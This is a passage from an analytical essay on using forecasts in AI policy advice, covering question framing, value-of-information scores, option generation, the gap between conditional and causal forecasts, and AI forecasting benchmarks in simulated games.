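The former adviser still wants officials to use numbers, mainly because comparing them leads people to argue. In policy meetings, people can hide a disagreement behind words like "likely" and "could". If two of them write down probabilities that are 40 points apart, they have to explain the difference, and may find that one of them overlooked a risk. Forecasting can improve the framing in this way even when nobody in the room is a superforecaster. The former adviser competes with forecasting platforms for funding, and so has an interest in placing a low value on small gains in accuracy. The former adviser's account of how advice reaches ministers is more persuasive because it draws on experience of writing that advice.

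The wording of the question can change the advice the minister gets from the same forecast. Suppose good forecasters see a 20% chance that AI will reach a dangerous level within two years, and a licensing law would take two years to pass and bring into force. If the minister asks when AI will reach that level, the answer is "probably not within two years". The 20% chance is also below the 27% threshold for requiring a licence, so the adviser recommends no rule for now.

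Suppose the minister asks instead which rule would still work if the dangerous level came early. The adviser sees that an ordinary licensing law would start too late in the case that worries the minister. So the adviser looks for things the government could do sooner, such as drafting the law in advance, hiring people to test the models, or agreeing with companies on what they would do in an emergency. The forecast is still 20%, but it is no longer a reason to do nothing.

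People can analyse a problem carefully and still be working on the wrong question. *Surprising but true* (Nutt, 1999) describes an Ohio agency with a growing backlog of appeals over social security benefits. The director and staff thought the problem was slow handling, so they analysed the backlog and began to process similar claims in batches. The backlog kept growing until a claim took a year. Then the director happened to find a loophole that had accidentally loosened the eligibility rules, and the legislature closed it. A forecaster could have predicted the size of the backlog perfectly every month without asking why so many claims were arriving.

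### Measuring the value of a question

Defenders of forecasting can reply that researchers can measure question choice too. In *A neglected dimension of good forecasting judgment*, Merkle, Steyvers and colleagues (2017) studied which questions forecasters chose to answer. Good forecasters tended to answer more questions than bad ones, and including these choices in a statistical model could improve its estimates of forecasters' ability. This could help an organiser identify talent. But the forecasters were choosing from existing questions, so we can infer little from the finding about who would write good ones.

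The Forecasting Research Institute has tried to measure how informative forecasting questions are. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) starts with an "ultimate question" about the distant outcome that people ultimately care about. In this case, the question was whether AI would cause human extinction by 2100, defined as a fall in the world population to below 5,000. A conditional tree is a diagram of earlier events that would make the ultimate outcome more or less likely. Its purpose is to find events that forecasters can check within a few years or decades and from which they could learn a lot about the outcome.

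The researchers interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters for about an hour each. Each person first gave a probability of extinction. They then thought of events that seemed at least 10% likely and would raise that probability a lot, usually working through three successive dates, and estimated the new probability if each event happened. The researchers turned these suggestions into 75 questions with precise rules for settling the answer. Eight skilled forecasters, seven of them official superforecasters, spent about a minute on each question to help narrow the list. They then spent about 20 minutes on each remaining question, estimating how likely the event was and how likely extinction would be if the event happened.

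From these estimates, the researchers calculated each question's value of information, which is how much a forecaster expects to learn about the ultimate question from the answer. If *U* is extinction and *c* is the earlier event, then:

value of information = *P*(*c*) × *D*(*P*(*U*|*c*), *P*(*U*)) + *P*(not *c*) × *D*(*P*(*U*|not *c*), *P*(*U*))

Here *P*(*U*|*c*) is the probability of extinction if the event happens. *D* measures the distance between a new probability *q* and an old one *p*:

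*D*(*q*, *p*) = *q* ln(*q*/*p*) + (1 − *q*) ln((1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*))

*D* is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is the improvement in logarithmic score that a forecaster expects from replacing *p* with *q*, assuming *q* is right. A question gets a high value only if the event is reasonably likely and would change the forecaster's mind, or if the change would be enormous.

Someone who thinks extinction is almost impossible expects to learn very little about it from any question. To compare people fairly, the researchers divide a question's value to a person by the value of being told whether extinction will happen. That maximum is −*p* ln *p* − (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *p*), where *p* is the person's probability of extinction.

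One of the highest-scoring questions asked whether AI systems would shut large numbers of people out of ordinary life by 2030. It would resolve yes if, for example, AI systems prevented at least 5% of a country's voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election. One superforecaster gave this event a probability of 0.5%, and put the risk of extinction at 0.1% overall and 10% if the event happened. The question's score is calculated from these three probabilities.

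| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction risk if the event does not happen | (0.001 − 0.005 × 0.1)/0.995 | 0.0005 |
| Amount learned if it happens | *D*(0.1, 0.001) | 0.367 |
| Amount learned if it does not | *D*(0.0005, 0.001) | 0.00015 |
| Value of information | 0.005 × 0.367 + 0.995 × 0.00015 | 0.00198 |
| Maximum possible | −0.001 ln 0.001 − 0.999 ln 0.999 | 0.00791 |
| Share of the maximum | 0.00198/0.00791 | 25% |

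The share is high because half of the total extinction risk this forecaster estimated comes from worlds where the event happens (0.5% times 10% is 0.05%, out of 0.1%). The other seven forecasters thought the event was more likely, but most of them changed their minds little or not at all. The average score was 3.55% for all eight and would have been about 0.5% for the other seven alone.

McCaslin and colleagues compared the questions they developed from interviews with popular AI questions from two forecasting platforms. Among questions that would resolve by 2030, the interview questions were on average nine times as informative (p = 0.025). For later dates, they were eleven times as informative, but the difference was not statistically significant. One of the platform questions, whether machines would match human intelligence by 2040, had attracted more interest than any other long-range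 AI question on Metaculus. It scored 0.14% with the superforecasters, meaning that they expected to learn almost nothing about the danger from the answer. A minister who asks only when AI will reach a given level may therefore learn little about the risk.

A separate group of experts worried about AI gave that question a score of 4.19%. The two groups' scores differed even more on the question of whether, by 2070, there would still be no highly capable AI system that had passed tests of alignment (whether it does what people intend). The experts' average score was 14.7%, and the superforecasters' was 0.37%. These averages are rough because they come from eight superforecasters and four to six experts per question, but they support the strategy adviser's claim that a question's importance depends on who is asking.

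Choosing questions on someone else's behalf also proved hard. To save the experts' time, colleagues who knew their views well helped pick the questions for the final survey. The researchers added one question at random from those that both these colleagues and the superforecasters had ranked in the bottom half. This question, on whether AI would be buying goods and services autonomously, turned out to be the second most informative of the seven the experts saw for 2030, based on their answers.

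The method makes question choice more systematic, but somebody still has to choose the ultimate question. A tree that starts from extinction would give the wrong priorities to a minister mainly worried about fraud or unemployment. The scores also depend on how people expect to change their minds, and researchers can't start comparing those expectations with what people actually do until the first questions resolve in 2030.

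An adviser can also learn a lot about an outcome without being able to improve the decision. The earlier forecaster's report of either 30% or 60% could not have improved the decision of a minister whose own estimate was 40%. By the same formula, however, that report has about 6% of the maximum value of information, nearly as much as the superforecasters' best question. An adviser could use the score to find promising questions and then check which answers would change the choice.

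Conditional trees take a lot of work to build, and McCaslin and colleagues suggest that language models could do some of it. In February 2026, Metaculus announced a prototype called Radiant that lets people link forecasts together on a kind of whiteboard, with AI helping to write the questions. A tool like this could make it easier to explore a frame, but the minister would still have to say what the exploration was for.

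### How many good options people miss

After choosing the question, an adviser needs a list of possible actions, and experiments suggest that most people's lists are much too short. *Research and Theory on Predecision Processes* (Gettys, 1983) sums up six years of studies for the US Navy's research office. In the main task, University of Oklahoma students played student representatives on a committee and wrote down every solution they could think of for the campus parking shortage, with no time limit. The researchers sorted everyone's ideas into a tree, with general approaches as limbs and particular solutions as branches, and had other people rate the ideas' quality.

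The average student listed about eleven ideas, two or three of them good enough to be serious candidates. The students' combined list had at least 25 ideas of that quality. Only 7% of the students thought of the highest-rated one, improving the campus trolley and transit systems. Many more, 63%, thought of a multi-storey car park, which was getting a lot of publicity in the student newspaper at the time.

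The students had little sense of how much they had missed. When the researchers asked how many good solutions remained, the typical answer was about three. Gettys compares the problem to high blood pressure, which patients can have without feeling anything wrong. Offering up to a dollar for each good idea made no appreciable difference.

Judging one person against the combined ideas of many is a little unfair, and the cut-off for a good idea was arbitrary. But a few students came close to the full list, so the standard was not impossible. The results were similar when experts did the rating, and when students worked on a second problem, about housing a penniless friend.

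The students were capable of thinking of many of the missing ideas. In one experiment, the researchers waited until people said they could think of nothing else and then gave them hints. Some got general strategies, such as finding more parking without building any. Others got specific examples of the same strategies, such as painting the lines closer together. The general hints led to an average of 3.4 further solutions, and the specific ones to 1.3. The students had apparently defined the problem as a lack of parking spaces, which kept them from using what they already knew.

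Licensing may come to mind in AI policy because people are already discussing it. An adviser could use general hints to think of other options. Asking how the government could reduce harm without deciding in advance who may train a model might suggest making companies pay for damage, requiring them to report accidents, or setting security standards. Asking how the government could avoid acting too early might suggest preparing a rule and delaying its start.

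The conditions that help people find options seem to differ from those that help them forecast. Tetlock and colleagues found that forecasters did better working together than alone. In the parking experiments, two people who talked face to face did no better than one person alone, and worse than two people who worked separately and then combined their lists. An office that forecasts well through discussion might therefore do well to have each person list policies alone before the group discusses them.

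Generating options and forecasting may also require different abilities. The people who were best at generating options in Gettys's studies scored high on divergent thinking, the ability to produce many different ideas. Graduate students chosen for their expertise also did very well, but they did just as well on a problem where their expertise was irrelevant, and they had scored about twice as high as undergraduates on divergent thinking. In a related task, where people had to suggest possible explanations for some facts, success had little to do with inductive reasoning or general mental ability. But early results from the forecasting tournament suggested that a standard test of reasoning with patterns helped predict forecasting accuracy.

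This comparison is indirect, because the studies are thirty years apart and used different people and tests. Still, it suggests that a strong forecasting record is weak evidence that someone can find good options.

Evaluative and generative work partly overlap, since forecasters also have to imagine how things might happen. In the experiments on explanations, people listed the correct explanation only about half the time and were far too confident in the ones they did list. A forecaster with this weakness will give too little probability to events that arise in unexpected ways, which will eventually worsen their Brier score. An adviser who fails to think of a good policy faces no such penalty, because nobody scores missing options.

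Managers making real decisions consider few options. Nutt studied 356 decisions by senior managers in the United States and Canada, about a quarter of them in public agencies. The managers developed several options in fewer than 20% of these decisions. Decisions with several options succeeded 70% of the time, compared with 56% for the rest.

"Success" here means that the organisation put the decision into practice and was still using it two years later. A merger counted as a success if the companies completed it, whether or not they benefited. By this measure, a licensing law that stayed in force would be a success even if it prevented no harm. Managers with more time or less opposition may also have found it easier both to develop options and to carry out their choice. So the 14-point difference is reasonable evidence that having several options is associated with getting a decision adopted,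 but much weaker evidence that it leads to a better decision.

The study is more informative about why the lists are short. In 37% of the cases, managers started from a ready-made idea and did not look for another. One air-conditioning company accepted another firm's proposal for a solar heat pump and spent eight years trying to develop a part the pump needed. The chief executive never tried to redesign the pump without that part or to find another way to save energy, and gave up only when energy prices fell. Nutt attributes such cases partly to the pressure on managers to look decisive. Ministers face the same pressure, and announcing a licence looks more decisive than asking for more options.

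### The value of a new option

Suppose someone in the minister's office does ask for a longer list, and an official suggests preparing a licence that takes effect only if a set warning sign appears. If progress is fast, this option has a loss of 35, which is more than the 20 for a licence now, because some harm happens before the rule starts, but far less than the 100 for no rule. If progress is slow, the loss is 8, which covers the preparation and the risk of a false alarm. Like the other losses, these are invented.

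With a 30% chance of fast progress, a licence now has an expected loss of 27, and making no rule has an expected loss of 30. The new option's expected loss is 0.3 × 35 + 0.7 × 8, or 16.1. By adding it, the official has reduced the minister's expected loss by 10.9 units compared with the licence, using the same forecast.

A better forecast could also have reduced the loss. For example, a well-calibrated forecaster might have a 60% chance of reporting 10% and a 40% chance of reporting 60%. Perfect foresight would reduce the loss further, because the minister would require a licence only when progress was going to be fast.

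| What the minister has | Expected loss |
|---|---|
| The two original options | 27 |
| The two original options and the forecaster | 15.6 |
| All three options | 16.1 |
| All three options and the forecaster | 15.6 |
| The two original options and perfect foresight | 6 |

The new option is worth about half as much as perfect foresight and nearly as much as a report from a very good forecaster. Adding it to the original two options also reduces the value of that report to the minister from 11.4 units to half a unit, because the new option does fairly well whether progress is fast or slow.

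Other options would make forecasts more valuable. For example, an emergency shutdown of all frontier training might have a loss of 5 if progress is fast and 60 if it is slow. Its expected loss is 43.5, so a minister with only the 30% estimate of fast progress would never choose it. A minister with perfect foresight could order it only when progress was going to be fast, which would reduce the expected loss from 6 to 1.5. An adviser therefore cannot say what a forecast is worth without knowing the options it would help the minister choose between.

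The trigger option also needs a good warning sign, and conditional trees can help find candidates. But the value-of-information score does not account for whether a sign comes in time, and a highly informative sign can come far too late to serve as the trigger for a licence. For example, the superforecasters' most informative question, with an average score of 6.34%, was whether AI would unintentionally kill more than a million people by 2050 and the world would then fail to reduce the risk of it happening again.

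A more practical sign might be a finding, after a costly incident, that a leading company's AI system had behaved deceptively. That question scored only 0.98%, but the superforecasters gave the event a 32% chance by 2030, and it could happen early enough for a licence to prevent most of the harm. If the minister chose a sign that came too late, the loss under fast progress would be 80 instead of 35. The trigger option would then have an expected loss of 29.6, and requiring a licence now would be better.

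## Predicting what a policy would change

The minister's table assumes that a licence would cut the harm from fast AI progress from 100 units to 20, and someone has to predict that cut. Take three questions about a proposed licensing law:

- Will AI cause serious harm in the next five years?
- If parliament passes the law, will AI cause serious harm in the next five years?
- Would passing the law change the risk of serious harm?

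Tournaments mostly score forecasts of whether something will happen. Adding "if parliament passes the law" to the question makes the answer a conditional forecast, which is the probability of an outcome given that another event happens. That doesn't tell a minister what effect the law would have, because parliament may pass it for reasons that also affect the risk. To estimate the effect, the minister needs two causal forecasts: the probability of harm if the government brought in the law, and the probability if it didn't, with everything before the decision unchanged.

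Lee, Merrill and Karger (2026), in *ForecastBench-Sim*, write the three quantities as *P*(*Y*), *P*(*Y*|*X*) and *P*(*Y*|do(*X*)), where *Y* is the outcome, *X* is the other event, and "do" means that somebody makes *X* happen instead of merely learning that it has happened.

### How a useful law can look harmful

Conditional forecasts can mislead a minister even when every probability in them is correct. Suppose there is a 20% chance of a warning incident, such as an AI system knocking out a city's phone network for a day. Parliament has an 80% chance of passing the licensing law after an incident and a 10% chance otherwise. After an incident, the chance of serious harm is 30% with the law and 40% without it. If there is no incident, the chance is 5% with the law and 10% without it. The law therefore reduces the risk in both situations.

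Out of 1,000 imagined futures, an incident happens in 200, and parliament passes the law in 160 of those. It also passes the law in 80 of the 800 without an incident.

| | Futures | Futures with serious harm | Share with harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident, law | 160 | 48 | 30% |
| Incident, no law | 40 | 16 | 40% |
| No incident, law | 80 | 4 | 5% |
| No incident, no law | 720 | 72 | 10% |

Parliament passes the law in 240 futures, and harm follows in 52 of them. It doesn't pass the law in the other 760, and harm follows in 88. So a perfect forecaster would put the chance of harm at about 22% if the law passes and about 12% if it doesn't, which would make the law look dangerous.

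The reason is that two-thirds of the futures with the law also had an incident, compared with about 5% of the futures without it. Incidents are a sign of dangerous AI and also lead parliament to act. Statisticians call a common cause like this a confounder.

To repair the comparison, the forecaster first conditions on the incident, comparing futures with an incident only with each other and doing the same for futures without one. The forecaster then combines the two comparisons according to how common incidents are overall, which is 20%, whatever parliament does later:

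risk with the law = 0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 5% = 10%

risk without the law = 0.2 × 40% + 0.8 × 10% = 16%

The law cuts the risk by 6 percentage points. The conditional forecast of 22% averages the same 30% and 5%, but with weights of two-thirds and one-third, because those are the proportions among the futures in which the law passed. If serious harm is a loss of 100 units, the law is worth having as long as its burden is less than 6 units. A minister who mistook the conditional forecasts for the law's effects would reject it even if it imposed no burden.

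A tournament would not correct this mistake, because the scoring would work properly but the minister would have asked the wrong question. Forecasters asked for the probability of harm if the law passed would be scored only if it did pass, and their best answer would be 22%. A forecaster who gave the causal answer of 10% would have a worse expected Brier score, 0.183 compared with 0.170 for one who said 22%.

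If parliament decided by tossing a coin, incidents would be equally common with and without the law, and the conditional forecasts would be 10% and 16%, the same as the causal ones. Randomised trials work for this reason. Governments seldom choose laws at random, so an adviser usually has to find the common causes and allow for them.

Allowing for confounders is harder in practice than in the example, which has only one. Parliament might also act because officials have seen secret evidence about a dangerous model, and a forecaster who didn't know about the evidence couldn't allow for it. Allowing for the wrong things also causes errors. If the law works by making companies test their models for longer, then comparing only futures with equal amounts of testing would hide its benefit. Conditioning on the incident is safe here because it happens before the law is passed. If the law had come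 first, it might have prevented the incident, and conditioning on the incident would then hide part of the law's effect.

The law cuts the risk by 10 points after an incident and by 5 otherwise. A minister who already knows whether there has been an incident can use the figure for that case instead of the average effect.

### The same reversal in an AI forecast

FutureSearch's *Introducing Decision Forecasts* describes a very similar case with a real AI model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. Asked about a legislative pause on frontier AI training in the United States before the end of 2026, the model gave a 62% chance of an AI-caused event doing more than $1 billion of damage if the pause passed, and 8% if it didn't. Someone who read these numbers as the effect of the pause would conclude that it makes such a disaster nearly eight times as likely.

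The model's explanation contradicted that reading. It put the pause's chance of passing at 1.5%, on the grounds that the president and Congress opposed such measures and only a severe shock could change their minds within weeks. In most of the futures with a pause, therefore, something had already gone badly wrong. This is sensible as a conditional forecast, but a policymaker who saw only the two percentages could easily draw the opposite of the right conclusion.

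Conditional forecasts are still useful when the minister wants a warning sign, as with conditional trees, because a sign can predict the danger without causing it. They become misleading when the condition is the minister's own decision.

Better wording cannot fully solve the problem in prediction markets, because they have to pay out on events that people can observe. A post on Astral Codex Ten suggests that AI forecasters might avoid it, because a user can ask them for the causal answer. However, nobody can check that answer afterwards.

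Companies already sell both kinds of forecast. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that FutureSearch, Mantic and Preseen all offer conditional forecasts. According to *Forecast Conditional Scenarios*, FutureSearch's system forecasts the outcome with and without the condition in a single exercise, to keep the two answers consistent. FutureSearch directs users to a separate feature for causal forecasts when they control the condition, such as how much to fund a project.

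That feature works mainly by instructing the AI forecaster to imagine being in the room with a decision-maker who will choose soon, and to forecast the outcome under each alternative as a separate hypothetical. The forecaster has to include other people's reactions to the choice but, according to FutureSearch's *Decision*, should never reason from what the choice would reveal about the world. One of the company's examples is replacing the chief executive of Meta, which FutureSearch notes the board cannot do because Mark Zuckerberg controls about 61% of the votes. A forecaster making a conditional forecast would have to consider what extraordinary events had removed Zuckerberg, while one making a causal forecast can simply suppose that he has been replaced.

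FutureSearch says the method needs four things: a specific person who decides, enough context from that person, a decision that will come soon, and a decision that is hard to reverse. A grant to a charity usually meets all four. A licensing law fits much less well, because parliament has to agree, the process may take two years, and a later government can repeal the law. The company says it has no general solution and did not fix the training pause example.

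It also says the feature appears to work as well as a great human forecaster giving advice, but bases this on reading the system's reasoning. The track record it cites covers only the underlying forecaster, so a buyer has no comparable evidence about the causal forecasts. The company's warning that a causal question can have several meanings is more convincing. For example, the effect of a licence depends on whether other countries copy it and whether companies move abroad, so the minister has to say which reactions the forecast should include.

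Alexander describes another approach, based on conversations with researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute. An AI forecaster could make conditional forecasts for every combination of many background variables, then change only the policy. This applies the repair from the licensing example on a larger scale. Ten yes-or-no variables give 1,024 combinations, which is far too many for a person but possible, though expensive, for a machine. At least one company is trying something similar, but Alexander knows of no study of how well it works. More computing power would not help if the forecaster left out an important common cause.

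### How well AI forecasters handle conditions and interventions

The best AI forecasters do about as well as very good human forecasters on ordinary questions, but there is less reason to trust them on conditional ones. According to Alexander, the Forecasting Research Institute tested this around November 2025 and found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions, apparently because they did not fully understand the concept. Alexander does not give the test's design or numbers, so it is hard to tell how large the gap was or whether the conditional questions were simply harder. The experts Alexander spoke to expected gradual improvement and thought AI was still behind the top superforecasters. They would not guess whether it was better than an average smart person, but expected a new benchmark to give a clearer answer within months.

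The institute's plan for causal forecasts uses Freeciv, a free strategy game modelled on *Civilization*, in which rival civilisations found cities, trade, do research and fight. Researchers can save a game, change one thing and play on from the same point, which they can't do with a real country. In the June version of ForecastBench-Sim, Lee, Merrill and Karger ran two such tests, switching a civilisation's government to a republic in one and giving a civilisation 500 extra gold in the other. Nine AI models showed small gains on both tests, but the researchers call the tests demonstrations.

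A larger version, *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and colleagues, 2026), followed in November. The researchers played eight games to turn 60, then replayed each 1,000 times with different random numbers. If a city falls in 300 of the 1,000 replays, its true probability of falling is 30%, so they can compare a forecast with that probability instead of a single outcome. They gave 24 models a written report on the game at turn 60 and asked for a probability. Then they revealed one true fact about what happened later and asked again.

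When the fact should have changed the probability by more than five points, the models changed their forecasts in the right direction 86% to 94% of the time. But they changed them by the wrong amount so often that learning the fact did not make them more accurate on average. After learning it, their average squared error was 0.119, equivalent to being about 34 points off every time. A forecaster who knew the true probability before the fact came out, and then ignored the fact, would have had an average squared error of 0.015, equivalent to being about 12 points off. Most of the models' error therefore seems to come from forecasting the game poorly before learning the fact, and only a little from how they used it.

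The same study had models read a report on the first 20 days of a simulated outbreak among 5,000 people and forecast later infections. Some questions added that 25%, 50% or 90% of the population would receive an effective vaccine on day 21. On these, all 23 models in the comparison did better than a crude baseline that ignored the vaccine, and more capable models generally did better. On the questions without a vaccine, however, only 7 of 24 models beat a set of textbook equations that used the same report.

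These results probably understate what the best AI forecasters can do, because the researchers used the lowest reasoning settings available and none of the companies' research tools. The results also don't cover the minister's main difficulty, because the vaccine questions state that vaccination will happen and give the model no reason to think that vaccination signals a worse outbreak. A model could answer these questions well and still give 62% when a policymaker wants to know the effect of a pause. A harder test would simulate a government that vaccinates only when an outbreak looks bad and ask for both the conditional and the causal forecast.

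### Getting the size of an effect right

*CivWorldBench* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven language models on a wider range of interventions in Freeciv. The researchers edited saved games, for example by changing a civilisation's treasury or its attitude to its rivals, and continued each game with and without the edit. They also made placebo edits that should have had almost no effect. The models had to predict how much each edit would change outcomes such as a civilisation's economy or military strength.

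The score for the size of an effect is 1 minus the total error divided by the total size of the real effects. A perfect forecaster scores 1, and a forecaster who always predicts no effect scores 0. In the licensing example, the law lowers the risk by 6 points. An adviser who predicted a fall of 15 points would be right about the direction but would score 1 − 9/6, or −0.5, because the 9-point error is larger than the effect.

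The models did much the same. Most of them predicted the direction of effects better than chance. But all eleven scored below zero on the size of effects in the main set of games, from −0.08 for Claude Opus 5 to −0.65, which means they would have scored higher by predicting no change. Random variation between replays limits the best achievable score to about 0.39, but it cannot explain negative scores. The models tended to overreact, and they changed their forecasts about as much for placebo edits as for real ones. An adviser with the same habit would make every proposal look important, including those that would change little.

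Skill at ordinary forecasting did not reliably carry over to predicting what a policy would change. GLM-5.3 was the best model at forecasting quantities when nobody intervened, but it scored only about half as high as Claude Opus 5 at predicting the direction of a policy's effects.

Li and colleagues also tested advice directly by having one AI player make plans in 36 games and comparing the plans it made with an adviser's help to plans it had reviewed alone. Of the four advisers, Kimi K3 was the best at ordinary forecasting but gave the worst advice, which lowered the player's score by 0.66 points on average. GPT-5.6 Sol forecast less well, and its advice raised the score by 1.40 points. With only four advisers, this could be a coincidence, but it is rare direct evidence on whether better forecasters give better advice.

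In one case, the AI player had treated a conditional probability of losing cities as a certainty. Claude Opus 5 pointed out the mistake and recommended spending the remaining gold on one well-protected defender, which saved two cities. In another, Sol recommended raising taxes to pay for defences against an attack that never came, and the civilisation lost research as a result. Li and colleagues treat this as worse advice, although a precaution can be sensible even if the danger never comes.

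### FOCUS and the limits of replayed games

Researchers used replayed games to study human judgment years before they tested language models this way. In 2017 IARPA, the agency behind the tournament that produced the superforecasters, proposed a programme called Forecasting Counterfactuals in Uncontrolled Settings (FOCUS). Intelligence Community News' *IARPA posts draft FOCUS BAA* gave July 2018 as the planned start. A counterfactual forecast is a claim about what would have happened if something in the past had been different. IARPA's *Forecasting Counterfactuals in Uncontrolled Settings (FOCUS)* gives the example of a review concluding that analysts would have avoided a failure if they had double-checked their assumptions. Organisations routinely draw lessons from such claims but almost never find out whether they are true.

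Because nobody can rerun history, FOCUS had hundreds of people make predictions about complex simulations, including *Civilization* games played by computer. IARPA says the programme improved analysts' ability to learn from the past, but its summary gives no accuracy figures. Widmer (2021) reports that in a counterfactual forecasting competition on simulated games, teams did best when they pooled several judgments from each member, which worked better than giving more weight to members with better past performance. This result is weak evidence against relying on track records for this kind of question, since it comes from a single competition.

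A replayed game can show whether a forecaster understands the difference between observing an event and causing it, and whether they systematically exaggerate effects. Real policy offers few chances to measure either. Alexander argues that although the real world is harder to forecast than a game, the gap between ordinary, conditional and causal forecasting may be similar in both. This is plausible for errors of logic, such as treating a warning sign as a cause.

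Forecasting tests in the game Freeciv are less likely to reveal errors about how people behave. The game's computer players follow fixed rules, while companies facing a licensing law would hire lawyers, lobby for exemptions, move their training abroad or split one large model into several smaller ones. Predicting the effect of a licence largely means predicting these reactions. Lee, Merrill and Karger warn that skill in their game may not carry over to worlds with adaptive, human-like opponents. An edit to a saved game is also a much simpler change than a law, which takes effect slowly and which officials may enforce badly. A good result in the game is therefore only a weak reason to trust an adviser's causal forecasts, though a poor result is a good reason to distrust them.

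Some evidence suggests that errors in the game also appear in real data. In the November study, the models named a value they thought the outcome had only a 25% chance of exceeding. Outcomes exceeded it 56% of the time at the longest time horizon in Freeciv, and 82% of the time in historical forecasts of American measles cases 20 weeks ahead. But in May, *Is Capability a Liability?* (Merrill, Lee and Karger, 2026) had used Freeciv and the same measles records to argue that more capable models set the top of their range too high when growth might suddenly stop. The two studies measured different things and their findings don't strictly contradict each other, but they suggest opposite corrections. Both concern forecasts without any intervention, so they cannot show that skill at predicting the effects of actions would carry over from the game.

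### The estimated effect of Anthropic's training delay

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed pretraining its next model, the long first stage of building it, by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. The next day, the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, published *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*. In it, Lifland (2026) estimated that the delay would push back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, and said this was probably a slight underestimate.

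This forecast is causal because the group changed one input in a model of AI progress and compared the results, much as researchers do with a saved game. This avoids the confounding that would come from comparing companies that delay training with companies that don't, since a company might delay because it had become worried about its models. The delay barely affects the timetable because Anthropic's other research continues in the meantime.

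The same group has estimated the effects of other measures, which gives the number some context:

| Measure | Estimated delay |
|---|---|
| Anthropic postpones one pretraining run by six weeks | 2 to 3 days for dangerous capabilities |
| 14-day wait before using each new model for AI research | About 2 weeks for full automation of AI research, 4 weeks for nearly all white-collar work |
| 60- to 90-day wait, starting in January 2027 | About 2 months and 3.5 to 5 months for the same two milestones |
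| 15% cap on computing power for improving capabilities, starting in January 2027 | About a year for the "intelligence explosion" |

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) calls the figure for the cap a rough estimate. It applies to a period when AI rapidly speeds up its own development. The rows use different milestones, so they are not exactly comparable, but the differences between their estimates are large. If the estimates are even roughly right, someone who mainly wants more time before dangerous AI arrives should put little effort into getting companies to postpone individual training runs.

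In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) reach broadly similar results for waiting periods. They estimate that a 14-day wait would delay the arrival of superintelligence by 37 days, and a 60-day wait by 126 days. But they used the AI Futures Project's own model, so their agreement is not independent support for the model. If it is wrong about how much AI research depends on large new training runs, all these estimates could be wrong. No one will be able to score the estimate of 2 to 3 days, but observers can check some of the model's other predictions, such as how fast AI research speeds up.

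The estimate doesn't show whether Anthropic was right to delay, because it measures only the effect on the timetable. Suppose, using invented percentages, that security work during the six weeks lowers the chance of someone stealing the next model from 5% to 4%. The estimate would still be 2 to 3 days. To judge the delay, an adviser would also have to predict what the staff will achieve in the extra weeks, whether other companies will follow the example or use the time to get ahead, and what Anthropic and its customers will lose.

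Lifland, too, considers more than the timetable. The post counts practice at slowing down as another benefit of Anthropic's 14-day wait. It also recommends pausing AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious about a deal. Amodei considers a pause neither feasible nor desirable. Agreeing on the figure of 2 to 3 days wouldn't settle their dispute, which is about how many years of safety work are necessary, how China would respond to a pause, and whether companies can make AI safe without one.

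## Weighing values

Two advisers could agree on everything a policy would change and still recommend different things, because one cares more about a certain kind of harm. For example, in the minister's original choice between a licence and no rule, both advisers might put the chance of fast progress at 40%. One uses the losses in the table as given. The other gives each unit of harm half the weight, perhaps because much of it would fall on people in other countries, but counts forgone benefits in full.

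| | Expected loss with a licence | Expected loss with no rule | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm at full weight | 0.4 × 20 + 0.6 × 30 = 26 | 0.4 × 100 + 0.6 × 0 = 40 | Licence |
| Harm at half weight | 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 30 = 22 | 0.4 × 50 + 0.6 × 0 = 20 | No rule |

Both advisers made the same forecast, so they will get the same score for it. No scoring rule can rank one above the other, because no later event will show how much a unit of harm ought to count. Even if fast progress did 100 units of harm, the half-weight adviser could accept that figure and still think that adopting no rule was the right choice.

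The minister can also challenge a weight because it is inconsistent with the adviser's other advice, or because the minister or the voters would reject it. For example, an adviser who counts harm to foreigners in full when the subject is air safety, but not when it is AI, should explain why AI is different. An adviser's forecasting record doesn't help with either challenge.

It helps to know how much the weight would have to change to reverse the answer. At a 40% chance of fast progress, the licence is better as long as a unit of harm counts for more than about 56% of a unit of forgone benefit (0.6 × 30 divided by 0.4 × 80). A minister who hears only "require a licence" or "make no rule" cannot tell whether the advisers disagree in their forecasts about AI or in how they weigh harm against benefit.

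### An economic model of prediction and judgment

Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2019), in *Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity*, build an economic model around this division. They use "prediction" to mean information about which state of the world is likely, and "judgment" to mean working out the payoff from each action in each state. They assume that a person has to spend time and effort discovering these payoffs, which standard decision theory takes as given, and that discovering them "is not a prediction problem". Their "judgment" is narrower than strategic judgment because it leaves out framing and finding options.

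One of their examples is a bank that has to approve or refuse a credit card payment. The choice is easy if the bank knows whether the payment is fraudulent, but if it is unsure, it also needs to know how bad it is to turn away an honest customer compared with paying for a fraud. In another example, a machine reads a scan and gives a 66.6% chance that a mass in a patient's liver is benign and a 33.3% chance that it is malignant. Somebody still has to weigh the harm of a needless invasive examination against the harm of a missed cancer.

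The basic model has two states and two actions. One action is safe and has a known payoff, while the other is risky, and the decision-maker has to work out its payoff separately for each state. Suppose the states are fast and slow progress in AI, and the chance of fast progress is still 40%. On an invented scale where higher is better, voluntary testing of AI models is worth 7 to the minister in either state, while a licence is worth either 10 or 0. For each state, before thinking it through, the minister sees an even chance that the licence is worth 10, independently of its value in the other state.

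| What the minister has | Expected gain |
|---|---|
| Neither prediction nor judgment | 7 |
| A perfect forecast of AI progress | 7 |
| Worked-out payoffs for both cases | 7.75 |
| Both | 8.5 |

The forecast is worth nothing by itself, because a minister who learns that progress will be fast still thinks the licence is worth 5 on average, and so stays with voluntary testing. Working out what the licence is worth in each case helps even without a forecast, because there is a one-in-four chance that it is worth 10 in both cases, and then the speed of progress doesn't matter. A minister who has both the forecast and these values has a 50% chance of finding that the licence is worth 10 in the case that will occur.

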